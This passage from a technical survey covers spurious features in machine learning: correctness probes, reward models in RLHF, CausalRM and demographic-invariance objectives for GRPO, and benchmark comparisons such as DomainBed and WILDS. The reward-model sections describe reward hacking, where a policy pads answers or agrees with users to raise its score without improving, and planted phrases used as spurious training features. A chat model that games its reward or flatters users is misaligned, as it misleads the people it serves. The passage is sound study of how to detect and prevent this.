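| Facts about entities, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts about entities, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

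Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests. On the price questions, the linear classifier had scored 0.955 before the currency changed, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. The classifier had apparently learned signs of correctness that depended on the original wording, just as ordinary text classifiers can learn spurious features.

Huang and colleagues looked for intermediate results that belong to a correct solution, so their features were connected to the right answer as well as to the model's output. Other features a model uses may not indicate a correct answer. For example, a model that relies on negation to predict contradiction also uses a feature consistently, but finding that feature would only confirm that the model is using a shortcut.

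The method also requires a known solution and several extra runs of the model for each question. Before any shift, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810) on the exam questions, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format. It can identify answers to check or withhold, but it doesn't change them. Making the answers more accurate requires changing the model or its training.

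## Reward models and reinforcement learning for chat models

Developers train a chat model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. Since nobody has a formula for a good answer, the score usually comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, the chat model learns to produce that feature, whereas a classifier that relies on one makes mistakes when the feature is misleading.

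### How preferences become a score

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one that someone preferred. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a number r(x, y), and the standard Bradley–Terry model turns differences between these numbers into probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

σ is the logistic function. A one-point lead in reward gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which is ordinary training on pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model, called the policy, to raise its expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

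Length can raise a reward model's score even if nobody values length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable, the user's engagement, that makes answers both better and longer, while the reward model receives only a noisy measure of quality. Suppose engagement has variance 1, quality and length each equal engagement plus independent noise of variance 1, and the measure equals quality plus further independent noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of quality is then 0.6 times the measure plus 0.2 times the length. A policy that adds 10 units of padding raises its reward by 2 points without improving quality. With a perfect measure of quality, the weight on length would be zero.

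Agreement with the user is a different problem because annotators may actually prefer it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* represents this with an arrow from the spurious feature to the preference label. More data of the same kind can't remove this bias, and a reward model that ignores agreement may predict the labels less accurately.

A demographic detail in the prompt can change the score because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in race or gender. Skywork, a widely used type of reward model, scored the answers 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned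 a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman.

Reinforcement learning then creates a distribution shift. Long answers may have been better in the preference data, but the policy can make answers longer without making them better, much like setting X2 from outside in the three-variable example. This shift is worse than a random one because training favors answers that the reward model overrates. Gaining reward this way without improving is called *reward hacking*. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links it to reward models that are accurate on their training distribution but have not learned the causal structure behind the preferences.

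### Splitting the embedding in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to prevent this without naming the spurious features. Their model, CausalRM, turns the language model's embedding of a prompt and answer into two lists of numbers. The 128 numbers in z_c are meant to determine the reward, and the 512 in z_n are meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. Training minimizes

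L = L_pref + 0.001·(L_c + L_n + L_rec) − 0.05·L_adv

- L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, with a reward computed from z_c alone.
- L_c and L_n limit how much information each list carries. During training, each list is a random draw from a normal distribution that depends on the embedding, and these terms penalize its distance from a standard normal distribution.
- L_rec is the squared error in reconstructing the embedding from both lists together, which discourages the model from discarding information.
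- L_adv is the Bradley–Terry loss of a second predictor that sees only z_n. As in CausaLM, the predictor learns to lower its loss while the encoder learns to raise it, here by removing information about preferences from z_n.

These terms separate features that predict preferences from features that don't, but predictive features can still be spurious. If length predicts preferences in the training data, L_pref favours keeping it in z_c, and L_adv pushes it out of z_n. Only L_c counteracts this, and it also limits genuine features.

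Yang and colleagues prove that the genuine factors can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation. The proof assumes that the spurious features vary enough across environments and that z_c has the same distribution in all of them. But CausalRM's training uses no environment labels and has no term that enforces this invariance, so the theorem doesn't show that training correctly separates the genuine factors from the spurious ones.

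The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and dialogue. In the table, reward accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, and policy accuracy is the percentage of final answers that are correct after reinforcement learning. InfoRM limits information in a single list without splitting it, and GoalRM uses a contrastive loss.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
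|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, mathematics, in-distribution | 67.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Reward, mathematics, OOD | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Reward, dialogue, in-distribution | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Reward, dialogue, OOD | 59.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy, mathematics, in-distribution | 67.8 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Policy, mathematics, OOD | 83.1 | 49.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

CausalRM's reward accuracy exceeded the standard model's by 2.6 points on new datasets in both domains and by about 2 points in-distribution. It did slightly worse on three datasets (MATH, ASDiv and SHP). The new mathematics datasets were easier on average than the original ones, so they are not a demanding test.

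Policy accuracy improved more, by about 6 points over the standard reward model, but GoalRM achieved most of that gain without a causal split. In dialogue, a language model compared the policies' answers. On new datasets, the CausalRM policy won 51% of comparisons with the standard one and lost 16%. Against GoalRM, it won 32% and lost 18%, with the rest tied.

Tracking the mathematics policies through training gives the most direct evidence on reward hacking. The share of correct answers fell to varying degrees during training with the other reward models, but continued to track the predicted reward with CausalRM. The InfoRM policy often stopped writing its final answer in the required format, which explains much of its collapse in accuracy.

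### A planted prefix and an edited answer

Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature, the opening "Sure, here is the response:". They added it to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the dialogue training set, then to 30% of both in the test sets. If they added it to each answer independently, a model that chose the answer with the opening, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time in training. Minimising the preference loss therefore strongly favours using the opening.

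Even so, CausalRM lost only 1.7 points in-distribution compared with training on clean data, while the standard model lost 11.4. On new datasets, they lost 1.1 and 5.8 points respectively. CausalRM's drops are smaller than its loss function would suggest. Removing L_c, the only term that should work against the prefix, lowered the score by only 0.5 points in-distribution but by 4.1 on new datasets. Removing L_n lowered it by 6.7 and 2.2 points, and removing the adversarial predictor lowered it by 3.3 and 4.0. All the terms help, but the pattern doesn't clearly support the causal explanation.

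A reward model could be insensitive to such features because it responds weakly to everything, so it also matters whether its reward changes when it should. In mathematics, changing only the final answer from correct to wrong lowered CausalRM's reward in 86% of cases and the standard model's in 65%. Correcting a wrong answer raised CausalRM's reward in 87% of cases and the standard model's in 64%.

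### Penalizing a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* requires the user to name the spurious feature. It applies the independence penalty of Veitch and colleagues either to all answers together (the unconditional version) or separately to preferred and rejected answers (the conditional version). The paper's graph implies unconditional independence, but neither version was consistently better.

In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and reported the share of prompts for which *all* 50 contained the phrase. That share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. This measure can exaggerate the improvement. If each answer independently had the same chance of containing the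 phrase, the share would drop from 92.7% to 19.8% when that chance dropped only from 99.8% to 96.8%.

A second experiment turned sentiment classification into a preference task. Every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept changes the model's predictions, where 0 is ideal.

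| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced bias on every dataset. On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy by 16 points. Its low bias there is less impressive because a model that guesses at random also has little bias.

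Yang and colleagues compared this kind of penalty with CausalRM, specifying the spurious feature for the penalty. When the feature was length, reward accuracy on new mathematics datasets was 83.6% with the penalty and 85.6% with CausalRM. When it was the planted opening, accuracy on new dialogue datasets was 57.9% with the penalty and 61.2% with CausalRM. CausalRM's designers ran both methods, but the results suggest that naming an obvious spurious feature isn't necessary.

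### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

Some features should affect a chat model's answers to certain questions but not others. A user's gender, for example, matters for some health questions but not for mortgage questions. Demir and colleagues therefore built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 differing only in race (black or white) and 946 only in gender (female or male). Language models wrote and labelled the pairs under a policy developed with domain experts. The models labelled 1,737 pairs *invariant*, meaning both prompts should get the same advice, and 379 *dependent*, meaning a correct answer needs the attribute. For the other 466, either approach was acceptable.

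They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people, which left it with little demographic bias but made it unhelpful. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt (16 here), standardizes their rewards within the group, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

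Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on held-out prompts but widened the differences between groups. Of the five training methods compared, it ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. It also lowered all four ratings of open-ended answers, for substance, assumed ability, tone and unsolicited comments about the attribute.

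The reward model helps explain this. GRPO standardizes rewards within each prompt, which removes the reward model's constant preference for white and male prompts but not its preferences among answers. Scoring under the white prompt instead of the black one raised rewards by 0.33 points for answers the chat model had written for the white prompt, but by only 0.15 for answers it had written for the black prompt. Half the difference, 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is 0.15. GRPO therefore rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the group.

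Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase bias. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, training with an ordinary reward model raised the discrimination score from 0.007 to 0.018 when prompts stated the demographic directly. When prompts only implied the demographic, the score started much higher and fell from 0.334 to 0.224.

### Four ways to train for invariance

Let x and x′ be the two prompts of an invariant pair, and let y and y′ be answers to them. Demir and colleagues tried four changes to GRPO.

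**Response matching** penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under x and x′. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as pronouns.

**Reward symmetrization** gives each answer the average of its scores under both prompts. To score the answer under the other prompt, a function τ swaps demographic words, such as *she* and *he*, to fit that prompt. But averaging doesn't penalize a gap between the scores, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 gets 6, while an answer with scores of 5 and 5 gets 5.

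**Reward expectation matching** compares the average rewards of the two sets of answers. Let μ be the expected reward r(x, y) of the policy's answers to x, and μ′ that of its answers to x′. The objective is to minimize

½(μ − μ′)²

Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

(μ − μ′)∇μ − (μ − μ′)∇μ′

The reward model is fixed, so the policy can change μ only by changing the probability π(y | x) of each answer. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

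∇μ = Σ_y r(x, y)·∇π(y | x) = E[r(x, y)·∇log π(y | x)]

This is the usual policy gradient, which raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. Minimizing the objective means moving against its gradient, so each answer to x gets an extra reward of −(μ − μ′)·r(x, y), and each answer to x′ gets the corresponding reward with the opposite sign.

GRPO estimates these quantities from its samples. If r_i is the reward of answer i to prompt x, m_i the average reward of the *other* answers to x, and m′ the average reward of the answers to x′, the training reward becomes

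standardized r_i − α·(m_i − m′)·(r_i − m_i)

Leaving answer i out of m_i prevents its reward from biasing the estimated gap. Subtracting m_i from r_i doesn't change the expected gradient, because m_i doesn't depend on answer i and ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's answers. Demir and colleagues set α to 0.1. If the other answers to x have an average reward of 6 and those to x′ have an average of 5, an answer to x with a reward of 8 loses 0.2, and one with a reward of 4 gains 0.2. An answer to x′ with a reward of 7 gains 0.2 when the other answers to x′ average 5.

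The example also shows a risk, because giving the better-served group worse answers satisfies the objective just as well as giving the other group better ones. The ordinary reward, which stays in the formula, has to prevent this.

### Comparing answers under the same prompt

Reward expectation matching subtracts scores given under different prompts, but those scores have no common scale. Suppose the policy gives identical answers to both prompts, but the reward model scores every answer 0.24 points higher under the white prompt. The answers are already invariant, but the difference in mean reward, μ − μ′, is 0.24. Training would then make the answers differ between prompts to close a gap that comes only from the reward model.

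**Transformed reward expectation matching** removes this problem by scoring both sets of answers under x, and then both under x′:

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Within each bracket, both scores use the same prompt, so any prompt-specific constant cancels. The derivation then proceeds as before, except that each answer gets two corrections, one for each bracket. If the policy gives the same answers to both prompts, apart from words that τ swaps, both brackets are zero. Both brackets can also be zero when the answers differ in other ways, because a warm but vague answer and a precise one can have the same average reward.

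### What the four objectives changed

On held-out prompts without demographics, all four objectives reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO, so by that measure they reduced overall quality little, if at all. Transformed matching got the highest ratings for open-ended answers. In one example from the paper, about helping a grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the lower-rated of its two answers scored 95 out of 100. The lower-rated answer from ordinary GRPO, which told the user to search for a "Black Medicare navigator", scored 47. Three language models gave the ratings, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

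Demir and colleagues also measured how much higher the reward model scored answers written for a group than adapted answers written for the other group. The difference was close to zero before reinforcement learning. After transformed matching it was between 0.41 and 0.97 points, depending on the group, and after ordinary GRPO it was larger still for every group. None of the objectives fully preserved the starting model's invariance.

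Response matching did well on multiple-choice questions but much worse on open-ended ones. For a prompt about the role of a *male* change management executive, its policy output a description of an ordinary job, with a statement that gender doesn't matter. For a *female* executive, it added responsibility for gender inclusion. The average difference in next-word probabilities was tiny, but small differences can accumulate over a long answer. Symmetrization often added paragraphs of commentary about the user's group, perhaps because the reward model scored this commentary highly under both prompts.

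A model trained only to ignore demographics might ignore them when they matter. In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues added dependent prompts and prompts without demographics to the training data, and applied symmetrization or transformed matching only to the invariant pairs. With either objective, ratings of answers to dependent prompts stayed close to the starting model's, but they fell with ordinary GRPO. Judges found that all the models made similar use of relevant demographic information.

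The selective training improved written answers but did not reliably improve decisions on the benchmarks. The model trained with transformed matching answered fewer questions correctly than the one trained with ordinary GRPO when the right answer required treating groups differently. It kept its accuracy on questions requiring equal treatment, but its DiscrimEval gap ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

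### New data or the same attribute?

A reward model that resists a planted phrase may not resist features nobody planted. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) comes closer to testing this. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one respect. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when both are paired with an unrelated question, since neither answers that question and differences in length or style shouldn't matter.

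They tested it on reWordBench, which alters prompts and answers in 23 ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Their training did not target these changes. They mainly compared it with *RRM*, an earlier method that adds training pairs to reduce reliance on features unrelated to the prompt.

| Reward model | Original benchmark | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
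| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| *RRM* | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 85.2 | 67.9 |

The gain over *RRM* was 3.2 points on altered inputs and 2.6 on the originals, so most of it reflects a generally better reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), which rewards answers from which the prompt can be inferred, reports a similar gain of 3.6% over an ordinary reward model on a standard benchmark.

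Srivastava and colleagues also let each reward model choose the best of several sampled answers. With more answers to choose from, a reward model's errors have more chances to affect the choice, so a more robust model's advantage should grow. A language model judged their reward model's choice better about twice as often as the ordinary model's, but this ratio was the same for 4 answers (28% against 14%) as for 32 (45% against 22%).

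Demir and colleagues' results are narrower. They held out a quarter of the prompts in each run, so the improvement extends to new questions. But the held-out prompts came from the same sources and used the same race and gender contrasts, and they restricted the outside benchmarks to those groups too. They also chose α using the same ratings they used to compare the methods, and measured overall quality with the same reward model they used to train the policies. Testing the trained policies on age or religion would help show whether they had learned to disregard irrelevant facts about a user or only the four groups in their training data.

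## How causal methods compare with ordinary training across many datasets

Researchers who design a causal method usually also choose the shift it is tested on, the methods it is compared with, and how they are all tuned. A few groups have instead run many methods on many datasets under the same rules. Ordinary training does surprisingly well in these comparisons, and researchers disagree about why. Most of the datasets contain images or tables, so the results may not fully apply to text.

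### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, built a test suite called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They used it to compare 14 algorithms on seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried each algorithm with 20 random settings per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

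The experimenter then has to choose one of the 20 settings without using data from the new environment. One way is to pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Another is to leave out each training environment in turn and pick the setting that does best on the environments left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing with data from the test environment, but they don't consider this a valid test. The table gives average accuracy in percent. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features, and uses no causal graph.

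| Data used to choose settings | Seven datasets: ordinary | Seven datasets: IRM | Seven datasets: CORAL | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| A left-out training environment | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

IRM trailed ordinary training by 1 to 2 points. In the first row, almost all of that gap came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ordinary training 40.9%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 70.6% and ordinary training 70.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL's 1.8-point lead in the second row of their table is an exception, but they found no statistically significant improvement.

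The coloured digits show why the choice of settings matters. IRM led by 10 points when settings were chosen using data from the test environment, but by half a point when they were chosen using data from the training environments. (These scores average over three test environments, so they aren't comparable with those from the original experiment.) If colour predicts the label in the training environments, it also does so in held-out data from them, so picking the most accurate setting favours models that use colour. IRM may be able to find a better model, but a user without data from the test environment has no obvious way to recognize it.

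Near-ties with ordinary training in DomainBed also result partly from how the algorithms are designed. Many of them add a penalty and become ordinary training when its weight is zero. If tuning picks a very low weight, the resulting tie provides little evidence about the penalty itself.

The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing a small image network, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 58.0% to 63.3% on the five datasets that used them. Some earlier work had used the smaller network, which helps explain why ordinary training in DomainBed slightly beat the best published results on four standard datasets (81.9% against 81.6%).

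### WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with domain experts to collect ten datasets with more realistic shifts than coloured digits or cartoons, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. They kept only shifts that clearly reduced the performance of models trained the ordinary way. Two of the datasets contain text and one contains code. The first column of numbers shows ordinary training's in-distribution performance, and the others show performance under the shift.

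| Task and measure | In-distribution | Ordinary | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| Amazon reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 65.9 |

Koh and colleagues ran IRM on nine of the ten datasets, and it beat ordinary training only on the comments dataset. They attribute that gain to sampling, because their versions of IRM and CORAL drew examples from small groups more often. Group DRO, which trains directly for the worst group, did even better on that dataset. They tuned the methods on a separate validation set with its own shift, so poorly chosen settings are less likely to explain IRM's weak results here than in DomainBed.

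The score on the review task is the model's accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. This score was about the same for reviewers the model had seen in training as for new ones, so the low score seems to come from differences between individual reviewers, perhaps because some write less clearly or use the stars differently. If the same words mean four stars from one person and five from another, a single rule for everyone can't fix the problem.

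### Causal features against all features

No one can delete "genre" from a text, but anyone can delete a column from a table. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used this to test the causal idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features of each using published research:

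- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, education and former smoking were classed as causal. Diet was classed as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change what people eat. High blood pressure was classed as anti-causal. Of the 25 features, 4 were causal, 17 were arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 were anti-causal.

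Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models and chose among them by in-distribution accuracy. On all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the best in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, within the margin of error. Restricting models to causal features also didn't reduce the accuracy they lost in a new environment. On seven tasks, the restricted models did little more than predict the most common label. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features were almost useless alone but improved OOD accuracy when added to the causal ones. IRM and four related methods, which could run on eight tasks, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

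These conclusions held up in many checks. For each task, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the feature for the skill being tested helped. That skill is surely one of the causes of a correct answer, so the exceptions don't support choosing features because they are causal.

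The causal sets were very small, though. For predicting deaths in hospital, 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal. Under the theory, a predictor is robust if it uses *all* the direct causes of the target, but these sets contained only a few uncontroversial ones. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and say they are questioning whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, not the theory itself.

### A benefit on census data

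Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, report a more encouraging result on data from the American Community Survey, the source of four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. CAFE builds new features, such as the ratio of two existing ones:

1. It estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others.
2. Three reinforcement learning agents choose which groups of features to combine and how. They earn a reward when a new feature improves validation performance, and a larger one when it draws on likely causes.
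3. A standard classifier, XGBoost, trains on the result.

The table compares CAFE with the raw features and with GRFG, which also builds features by reinforcement learning but has no causal graph. Each cell gives the F1 score in percent before and after the shift.

| Task and shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 81.1 → 68.8 | 81.2 → 63.3 | 79.9 → 73.7 |
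| Employment, California to Texas | 80.9 → 66.6 | 75.0 → 39.2 | 80.4 → 76.5 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 68.8 → 59.7 | 75.7 → 37.1 | 78.9 → 72.1 |

CAFE beat the raw features by 5 to 12 points after the shift. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results, because CAFE favors likely causes without removing the other features, so it is closer to their "all features" condition than to their "causal" one.

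It is also unclear how much the causal graph contributed. On four other datasets, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the graph with groups based on correlation, and performance fell, by 8% on a wine dataset. They don't report that comparison for the census shifts. They also ran XGBoost with its default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned each method over 50 trials. A tuned model on the raw features might have closed some of the gap. GRFG's collapse suggests that elaborate constructed features can be fragile, so GRFG is a weak baseline.

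Malarkkan and colleagues also tested the limits of CAFE on industrial data with a known causal graph. Its advantage over GRFG was 4.3% with one true cause hidden and 1.2% with three hidden. The advantage disappeared when they greatly changed how the causes produce the target.

### How much an association has to weaken

One explanation for ordinary training's success is that real shifts rarely reverse an association. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the datasets on which Nastl and Hardt's causal features had fallen furthest behind. The relation to the target changed a lot between environments for many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, but barely changed for many non-causal features. Using only the causal features therefore meant dropping stable features and keeping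 unstable ones, which was unlikely to help.

They also simulated a case in which causal features win:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r contains the others, and s is 1 in training. (As printed, the formula also makes r an input to y, so the features in r are "non-causal" in name only.) They found that using all the features was better than using x alone when s stayed at 1, but worse when s changed to −1.

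The values in between show how large the shift has to be. Suppose r is a single feature, a and b are both 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A model trained on both features predicts x + r, and its squared error in a new environment is (1 − s)² + 1. A model trained on x alone has a squared error of s² + 1.

| Strength of the association in new data (s) | Error using both features | Error using x alone |
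|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r helps only if the association loses at least half its strength. Controlled experiments on text usually weaken it by much more than that, and often reverse it.

Natural shifts in text can be far milder. While assembling WILDS, Koh and colleagues also tried sentiment classification across product categories and years on Amazon, and across users and years on Yelp. They left these shifts out of the benchmark because performance didn't drop appreciably. A causal method has almost no room to improve robustness on tasks like these.

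Nastl and Hardt suggest a related reason. If environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best prediction for each case stays the same, so it makes sense to learn it as well as possible from all the features. This argument holds if "kind of case" refers to the features alone, but it can fail if label frequencies also change, as in the earlier calculation with negation words.

### Features that stand in for a missing cause

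Another explanation is that the dataset doesn't record all the causes, and non-causal features make up for the missing ones. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful. This depends on whether the review contains practical advice and whether the reviewer has long experience with the product.

| Review | Found helpful |
|---|---|
| Advice, experienced reviewer | 90% |
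| Advice, inexperienced reviewer | 50% |
| No advice, experienced reviewer | 60% |
| No advice, inexperienced reviewer | 20% |

Nobody records reviewers' experience, but the seller knows which reviewers are repeat customers. Readers can't see this, so it doesn't affect their votes. Two websites differ only in their share of experienced reviewers, which is 80% on the first and 20% on the second. On both, 90% of experienced reviewers and 10% of inexperienced ones are repeat customers, and half of the reviews contain advice, regardless of who writes them.

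On the first site, readers like 82% of reviews with advice and 52% of those without, so a model trained there with advice as its only input predicts "helpful" every time. A model that also uses the customer records predicts "not helpful" when a review has no advice and its author isn't a repeat customer.

| Features used | Accuracy on the first site | Accuracy on the second site |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (causal) | 67.0% | 43.0% |
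| Advice and customer records | 71.6% | 64.4% |

The non-causal feature raises accuracy at both sites and reduces the drop in accuracy between them, even though advice has the same effect at both. The causal model also predicts the most common label, as Nastl and Hardt's causal models often did.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) analyse a harder case, in which the missing cause is a hidden confounder that also affects the recorded causes. In one simulation, y rises with x within every environment, but environments with higher x have lower y on average, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and group DRO gave similarly wrong results. Adding information about each environment, such as its average x, recovered the right relationship, and adding a feature that reflects the hidden confounder improved predictions further. Reddy and colleagues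 conclude that a model should learn how relationships differ between environments instead of looking only for what is the same everywhere.

They also trained models on eight of the tabular tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The table gives average OOD accuracy in percent, without tuning.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
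| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal features raised XGBoost's accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the other features raised it by only 0.3 more. That last step slightly lowered accuracy for two of the other methods. So most of the benefit came from features that may well be causes. This fits the idea that the strict causal sets were incomplete better than the idea that clearly non-causal features are valuable.

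The evidence that hidden confounding is present in these datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the environment reveals about the label once the features are known, and get values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. These estimates must be badly inflated, because a yes-or-no label like the ones used here contains at most one bit of information, so the true values can't exceed 1. Even accurate estimates would show only that the relation between features and label changes across environments, which can happen for reasons other than confounding.

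### Benchmarks that may not test for spurious features

On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Models that gained accuracy by using spurious features should break this pattern. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern arises because the benchmarks don't contain shifts that make spurious features harmful. If so, ordinary training outperforms causal methods on these benchmarks because the benchmarks don't test for the problem that causal methods are meant to solve.

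Averaging can also hide the problem when a benchmark does contain such shifts. Suppose a spurious association holds in 80% of the test examples and reverses in the other 20%. A model that relies on it scores 95% on the first part and 55% on the second, averaging 87.0%. A model that mostly ignores it scores 88% and 75%, averaging 85.4%. The model that relies on the association gets the higher average, even though it scores 20 points lower where the association reverses.

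*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such parts of a test set. On widely used benchmarks, OODSelect found subsets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy had *lower* OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets made up over half of the standard test set. A search of this kind could also collect mislabelled examples, which better models get "wrong" more often, so it matters that the paper reports that the examples in a subset have something recognizable in common.

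This argument and the argument that real shifts are mild start from much the same observation, that relying on spurious features seldom lowers a model's score on benchmarks taken from real data. The benchmarks may be poor tests, or spurious features may seldom do much harm in practice. Which is true probably depends on how the model is used. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen points to critical situations where models need to be more robust to spurious correlations. A diagnostic model can perform well on average and still fail for patients at one hospital.

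Ordinary training can do much worse on some groups in naturally occurring data. On the comments dataset in WILDS, it was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on the worst demographic group. Methods that help there don't need a causal graph, but most of them need group labels.

### Rivals that need no causal graph

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss:

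minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of f_θ in group g)

Group DRO gives each group a weight. Training repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high loss and updates the network on the weighted loss. This works only if the losses differ between groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, the model fitted nearly every training example in every group, which left almost no difference in loss to correct. They therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularization or early stopping.

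When a dataset has no group labels, methods can use a model's errors instead. JTT and AFR give extra weight to examples that a first model predicts badly. JTT trains that model only briefly, so that it learns mainly the shortcut and errs mostly on examples where the shortcut fails. AFR takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer.

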